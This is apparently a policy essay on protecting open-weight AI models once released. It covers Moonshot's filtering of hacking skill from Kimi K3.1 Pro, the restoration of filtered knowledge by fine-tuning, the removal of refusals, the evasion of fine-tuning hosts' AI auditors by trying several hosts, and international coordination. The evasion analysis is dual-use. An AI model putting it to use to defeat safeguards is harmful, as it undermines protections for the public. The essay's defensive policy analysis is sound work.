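In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried removing dangerous material from the training data of a model that people use. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's most capable with open weights, in the class of models with about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, 3 trillion weights take up 1,500 gigabytes and need 19 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so few customers could retrain the model without renting machines or hiring a host.

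Moonshot noticed that its model became better at breaking into software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the skill to two sources: security material in the general training data, and security tasks among the exercises the model practised on. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, places the decision in the context of growing fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking.

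Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to take control of it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
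| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so most of the new hacking skill seems to have come from training unrelated to security.

It is plausible that filtering training data works less well against hacking, because hacking relies on ordinary programming skills. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the computer's memory will contain, write a small program, see it fail and fix it. A fact about a virus may appear in a few thousand documents that a filter can find, but practice at debugging is spread throughout the data that makes a coding model useful. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, general weaknesses caused most of the model's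 failures at hacking, which also suggests that hacking depends on general skills. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defensive security among the skills that filtering may be unable to separate.

The cuts look somewhat more effective when measured by failure rate. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%. When a model scores near the top of a test, a modest drop in its score can understate the difference on harder problems. Even so, a model that solves four out of five of these tasks is a capable tool for an attacker.

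Moonshot's experiment was also a limited test of filtering. The company built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and removed material only from the later training stages, so the model kept what K3 had learned from its original data. The scores are also from before any customer had fine-tuned the model on security material, so they don't show how well the reduction would withstand such tampering. Anyone who wanted to reverse it would have plenty of public writing on software flaws to train with.

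Refusals added little protection in the previous model, K3. The joint British and American assessment of K3, published by the American standards agency NIST, found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in hacking. It did not claim to have made the model harmless. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still weaker at hacking than closed models released at least three months earlier. It adds that open weights also help defenders, such as teams that check old software nobody has reviewed for years. Moonshot's aim is a reasonable standard for a company to set itself, but outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed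 models because it depends on Moonshot's own test.

### Putting the knowledge back

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions from the summaries of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this and worked well in combination with filtering. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries, no defence or combination of defences worked.

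O'Brien and colleagues give the usual reply, that a person who can find the right paper hardly needs the model. This is partly right, but experts search better than beginners because they know what to look for, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, an ignorant model with a search engine would be less useful to an attacker than a knowledgeable one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

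An attacker could also put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. Computing power would be no obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, but good data might be hard to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, although they are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That would deter a lone amateur but not a government, and neither group of researchers is sure how much of a barrier the data would be.

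Filtering training data also removes material that legitimate users need. A word list that catches weapons research also catches papers on vaccines, and the strict filter removed many harmless documents. General exams may not reveal what a virologist would find missing. A filtered model can still use what it reads, which helps such users because a hospital can connect the model to its own library. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could offer sensitive material only to people it trusts. With open weights, nobody controls what material users give the model, so an attacker can supply what was filtered out just as a virologist can.

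### Protection that travels with the weights

The main advantage of these safeguards across borders is that they require nothing of the host in Singapore. If a model never learned a dangerous subject, the host cannot recover that knowledge with ten examples, whether the host is careless, hostile or unaware of what the customer wants. The customer's government therefore needs no power over the host. The safeguards also cover people who train the model at home, whom screening would not reach. In Chan and colleagues' terms, they raise both c′, the burden of using a foreign host, and c, the burden of the best alternative.

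A strong safeguard would also make the remaining attempts to restore dangerous knowledge easier to notice. A customer can easily hide ten harmful examples, some 5,000 tokens, in an ordinary dataset. The attack on the filtered models used about 60,000 times as much text, all of it on sensitive biology, and a host that checked its customers' data at all would probably notice it. But larger and harder jobs also give customers more reason to pay for help, so a strong safeguard could reduce the number of people who try to restore dangerous knowledge while making hosts more useful to those who still do.

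These safeguards require the cooperation of the developer, who may be in a third country and has commercial reasons to hesitate. The developer has to filter the training data before the most expensive part of training, and may discover a mistake only at the end. Users of a model trained with TAR would notice the lost ability immediately.

A customer can also avoid a protected model by choosing another one. The burden that matters is the lowest among all the models good enough for the purpose:

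customer's burden = the smallest cost of removing or restoring what is needed, over all adequate models

One developer's effort therefore raises the burden only if its model is clearly better than the unprotected alternatives. In Moonshot's own test, V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the tasks, more than K3.1 Pro did after the cuts. Anyone put off by the 9.5 points K3.1 Pro lost could already use V4.1-Flash instead. A safeguard on the strongest open-weight model helps only until a rival publishes an equally strong model without one, which recent progress suggests may take only months.

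Suppose that restoring a filtered model's knowledge costs $50,000. That is far more than most customers could pay, but only one group has to pay it if that group then publishes the new weights. To judge whether its safeguard is strong enough, a developer therefore has to consider the budget B of the richest attacker who might share the result, as well as that of the typical customer of a fine-tuning service.

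## What governments would have to coordinate

A careful host protects the public only from customers who give up when it refuses them. The AI auditor that Egler and colleagues tested caught 56.2% of harmful jobs when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Suppose three hosts each use an auditor this good, and a customer takes the same harmful job to one after another. The chance that all three catch it is 0.562³, so the chance that at least one accepts it is

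1 − 0.562³ = 1 − 0.178 ≈ 82%

Better screening helps less than one might expect if customers are patient:

| Hosts tried | Chance of getting through if each host catches 56.2% | Chance if each host catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 19% |
| 3 | 82% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% |

The calculation assumes that the hosts decide independently, that every harmful job is equally hard to spot, and that the customer changes nothing between attempts. In practice, hosts with similar software would tend to miss the same jobs. If their decisions always matched, trying more hosts wouldn't help the customer, and the figure would stay at 44%. But the customer also learns something from each refusal, which pushes the figure up. The calculation also assumes that all three hosts screen their customers. If one doesn't, the customer is certain to get through by trying it.

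If each host told the others whom it had refused, and they turned those customers away too, a customer would get only one real attempt, and the chance of success would fall from 82% to 44%. If half the refused customers returned under a name the other hosts didn't recognise, the chance over three attempts would be about 60%.

If hosts share refusals, many more innocent customers will be turned away everywhere. If three hosts each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless jobs and decide independently, all three would refuse the same harmless job about one time in a million. If every host honours the first refusal, this would happen about one time in a hundred. Among 9,990 harmless jobs, every host would then refuse about a hundred customers, compared with almost certainly none if the hosts decided independently. Hosts should therefore share a refusal only after a person has reviewed it, and a successful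 appeal to one host should clear the customer with all of them.

### Four meanings of "coordination"

When governments promise to coordinate, they may mean that they will agree on definitions, require the same minimum checks, share warnings, or help each other enforce the law. Some of these require far more countries to take part than others.

Two countries are enough to start using common definitions. The European and American laws on large models rely on counts of computing operations, and none defines how far a model's refusals must decline before it counts as unsafe. If a German regulator told Singapore that a host was selling models "without safeguards", Singapore would first have to ask what Germany meant. A shared test would make the meaning clear. Countries that did not adopt the definitions would not harm those that did, but the definitions alone would not stop anyone from selling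 unsafe models.

Common minimum checks need far more countries to take part, at least if they are to stop customers who remove refusals on purpose. Every country with a host able to train the model has to join, because a determined customer will look for one that hasn't. Even that would not be enough for small models, because people can train them at home. For the largest open-weight models, a host needs one or a few servers with powerful accelerators. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that public cloud data centres operated in 39 countries and offered GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, in 30 of them. Thirty is probably too low, because the count is two years old and leaves out private data centres.

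Gomes also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. These two governments could therefore oversee most training of new frontier models, but they could not oversee fine-tuning in the same way, because a country with a tiny share of the world's computing power can still have plenty of servers with eight accelerators.

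A country that required its hosts to test and repair every model would, on its own, protect most of those hosts' ordinary customers from accidents. A clinic that wants a model for its medical notes, for example, has no reason to look for a lax host abroad.

Two hosts can start sharing warnings, even within the same country, and each additional host makes the warnings more useful. Warnings about customers raise privacy and fairness problems that warnings about incidents mostly avoid. For example, a host could describe a new kind of disguised dataset to other hosts without naming the customer who uploaded it. A warning scheme loses much of its effect if a host outside it offers the same models without checks, but the scheme can still help the police connect several attempts by one person.

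Only the countries involved in a particular case need to help each other with enforcement. In the hypothetical fraud, Germany needs Singapore's help to obtain the host's records, and perhaps Malaysia's if some of the evidence is on the rented computers. Thirty countries would need 435 separate agreements to arrange this pair by pair, which is one reason to prefer a single treaty. More than 70 states already belong to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that covers computer fraud and electronic evidence. Its members can help each other with fraud committed using AI without a new agreement about AI. They have less basis for helping when someone has only removed a model's refusals, because states often limit such help to conduct that is a crime in both countries.

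### The proposal to work through cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI developers partly through the companies that supply their computing power. These companies could protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already have similar duties under laws against money laundering.

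The proposal would require little new surveillance, because cloud companies already need to know how many chips each customer rented and for how long in order to bill them. Heim and colleagues argue that such data can show how much computing a job used and probably whether it was large-scale training or ordinary use of a model. Finding out what data a customer trained on would require access to the customer's files. Heim and colleagues suggest that special hardware might one day let a customer prove particular facts about a job without revealing anything else, but this is still at the research stage.

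The same feature makes the proposal a poor fit for fine-tuning. Heim and colleagues limited it to frontier models. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days, or about 130 million accelerator-hours. A fine-tuning job on eight accelerators for five hours uses 40 accelerator-hours, about one three-millionth as much. It would look like thousands of other small jobs in the bills, so the host is much better placed to notice a problem than the cloud company it rents from.

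A cloud company could still refuse to rent AI chips to a host that does not screen its customers, much as a bank must check a money-transfer business before opening an account for it.

Heim and colleagues warned that their scheme could fail if one country adopted it alone. Cloud companies already have data centres in many countries, and customers can use them remotely, so work could move easily. They expected malicious actors and high-risk projects to go where scrutiny was weaker. They also feared that some governments would encourage this to attract investment, comparing it to how Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies.

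One way to bring in more countries would be to create an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and presses countries to follow them. Another would be to form a "club" whose members sold advanced chips only to countries that supervised their use. The club would have leverage as long as the United States and its allies controlled the manufacture of those chips, but would lose it if other countries learned to make equally good ones. It could also hurt the American chip industry.

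Governments have adopted little of this proposal. Heim and colleagues built their American case study on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The closest measure now in force is the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, which resembles the record-keeping part of the proposal but comes from a single government. Governments have not created a computing counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force.

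### The Paris Call

The Paris Call, which President Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026, is the most detailed of the recent international statements. Its list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and adds that others may join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

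In the text, developers of frontier models acknowledge the risk that people will remove or get around safeguards, "including abliteration", which means editing refusals out of a model's weights. They also acknowledge that efforts to address this risk should preserve the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety. The text never mentions fine-tuning, but the risk they acknowledge includes it because fine-tuning is another way to remove safeguards. However, acknowledging the risk does not commit developers to any specific action, and the text places no duties on fine-tuning hosts.

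The governments and companies made more progress on definitions and warnings. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to share information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for this would help. The governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders. None of this obliges one government to help another obtain a host's records.

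*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The list has other important gaps for fine-tuning. It includes none of the countries involved in the hypothetical fraud, which are Germany, Singapore, Malaysia, China and the United States. Google, Amazon, Thinking Machines and Together AI all sell fine-tuning, but none of them signed. Hugging Face did, which may matter more than it seems, because many people share and download altered models through sites like it. A common rule on labelling or removing such models could reach people who never use a hosted fine-tuning service.

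### Other agreements and calls

Germany and Singapore did support an earlier statement. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call does not mention fine-tuning.

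The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quotation mentions fine-tuning or defines an incident. The White House called the subject "SI", for super intelligence, while the Chinese government called it "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported the channel and an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. Nobody is likely to use an emergency channel to report a suspicious order for fake bank letters, but it would be useful if an altered model were involved in a major cyberattack.

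President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Even a modest agreement between the two countries would matter for fine-tuning, because Chinese companies develop many of the leading open-weight models and American companies run many of the hosting services.

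At the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Countries still have to write the framework, so they could include fine-tuning. Proposals at the Security Council's meeting on 23 September give some idea of what they might agree on. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

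Amodei's suggestion has an advantage for fine-tuning because countries could more easily agree that a host must not knowingly train a model to help with biological weapons. They would struggle to agree on everything a model should refuse, since they disagree about political speech, religion and sex. A host's checks for help with biological weapons would also affect few legitimate customers.

Government AI institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The Paris signatories recognised its role in making test methods and results easier to compare. The network has no power over hosts, but it would be well placed to develop a common test of how well a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that such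 institutes can work together on a particular model.

### How DNA companies screen their orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA have faced a similar problem for about twenty years. A customer sends a genetic sequence online to a company, perhaps in another country, which makes the DNA and ships it. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but a few of the sequences ordered come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins. In 2006 the Guardian showed how weak the checks were by having a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in London.

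Several leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and ask questions or refuse the order if something looks wrong. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The companies had a common protocol before any government issued guidance. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and the British government did so in 2024.

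Competing companies in several countries agreed to spend money on checks that slow down their orders, even though no treaty and, in most cases, no law required them to. They could do so partly because the industry is small and specialised, and because a single disaster would damage all of them.

But a customer with bad intentions needs only one company outside the consortium, and companies that do screen can miss dangerous orders. In 2024 three researchers at MIT, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, reported placing disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, 36 of which sent the DNA. Membership of a scheme or a promise to screen is therefore weak evidence that the screening works. A government that wanted to rely on fine-tuning hosts would have to test them with disguised jobs too.

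Companies can also correct a shared weakness quickly once somebody finds it. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and most of the makers improved their software. On average, the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Hosts that used similar auditing software would risk all missing the same jobs, but they could fix a newly discovered weakness together.

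The American government has tried to strengthen DNA screening through its research funding. A framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so companies that had prepared for one set of requirements had to wait for another. Progress on sharing customer information has been even slower. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for companies to share data about possibly fraudulent or malicious customers, sixteen years after the consortium began.

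A government could also use its spending on fine-tuning to influence hosts. If public hospitals and universities bought only from hosts that tested and repaired every model, many hosts would adopt those checks for all their customers, because running two systems is inconvenient. This would mainly help prevent accidents, and it would not affect hosts that neither had nor wanted public customers.

Fine-tuning requests are harder to screen than DNA orders. A DNA company can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but nobody can list every harmful dataset, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. DNA is also shipped as a physical object, which customs officers can try to intercept, and the customer needs laboratory skill to use it, whereas a fine-tuned model arrives over the internet ready to use. If one customer obtains a harmful model and publishes its weights,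 refusing later customers achieves very little.

DNA companies face a version of the home-training problem too, because laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, and some no longer need a supplier for each order. Most customers still do, so DNA companies can screen a larger share of customers than fine-tuning hosts can.

### Objections to coordination

Some governments do not want international rules on AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that at the Security Council meeting, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance. Sovereignty is a better argument for the United States than for most countries, because its many hosts, leading developers and great influence over the supply of chips let it act alone where most others cannot.

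Poorer countries can object that others would write the rules for them. Gomes argues that open-weight models are one of the few ways for countries without large data centres to have AI suited to their own needs, and that restrictions would deepen their dependence on foreign companies. If the countries with most of the hosts agreed on strict checks, a health ministry in a country with no GPUs would have to satisfy rules it had no part in writing before it could adapt a model to a local language. That country's best protection would be a seat in the negotiations and rules limited to severe dangers.

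Governments may also misuse the information that hosts collect, since training data can contain medical records, business plans or a company's source code. Heim and colleagues point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist national intelligence work if asked, and to American surveillance orders in 2022 that gave officials access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that when a customer is in an allied country, the cloud company could report to that country's government instead of to Washington. For fine-tuning, hosts could also keep the datasets and share only a reviewed finding. These measures would reduce how much each government could see, but neither would satisfy a customer who distrusts every government involved.

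Small hosts have reason to worry that common checks will protect the largest companies, which can more easily afford reviewers, lawyers and an appeals office. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covered only customers with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where harmful jobs may cost less than a dollar. Governments could instead keep the required checks cheap by requiring a quick repair like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, and by paying for shared auditing software that any host could use.

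Badly designed coordination would also hurt safety researchers, whose fine-tuning jobs can look just like an attacker's. If one host refuses a job today, the researcher can explain the project to another. If hosts shared refusals, one mistaken refusal could lead every host to turn the researcher away. Research would then move to downloaded models on private machines, which is possible for small models but not for the large ones whose weaknesses matter most. One host's approval of a legitimate project should therefore carry over to other hosts at least as easily as a refusal.

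### Do companies really move to escape rules?

Heim and colleagues treat the movement of work to laxer countries as a serious risk, and Gomes believes it is already happening. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people get around restrictions on things they badly want, but neither involves moving work to another country to escape a safety rule. The smugglers were supplying chips that American export controls denied to their buyers, and the employees were ignoring their employers' policies.

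In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries do not have to give up safety rules to stay competitive. Abiri holds that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Companies can also threaten to leave and then stay. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but the Act became law and OpenAI still does business there.

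If Abiri is right to doubt that regulation drives companies abroad, a country has less reason to wait for worldwide agreement before it regulates its own hosts.

The evidence from other industries is more convincing about hosts than about their customers. A host that moves abroad may lose staff, nearby data centres and business clients who want a supplier under familiar law, so most hosts would probably accept a modest check instead. Environmental rules rarely make factories relocate because moving a factory is expensive, but a customer who wants to avoid a check only has to send a dataset to another country, such as Singapore, which costs almost nothing.

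Ordinary customers would have little reason to switch hosts if the check were quick and did not make the model worse. The customers most likely to leave would be those whose jobs the host had refused, or who expected a refusal. They could be a small share of the market and still include most of the people the rule was meant to stop, so governments could not tell whether the rule was working from figures on investment or the number of hosts in a country. Hosts could provide better evidence by counting how many refused customers later appear at another host, but they would have to share some information about refusals to do so.
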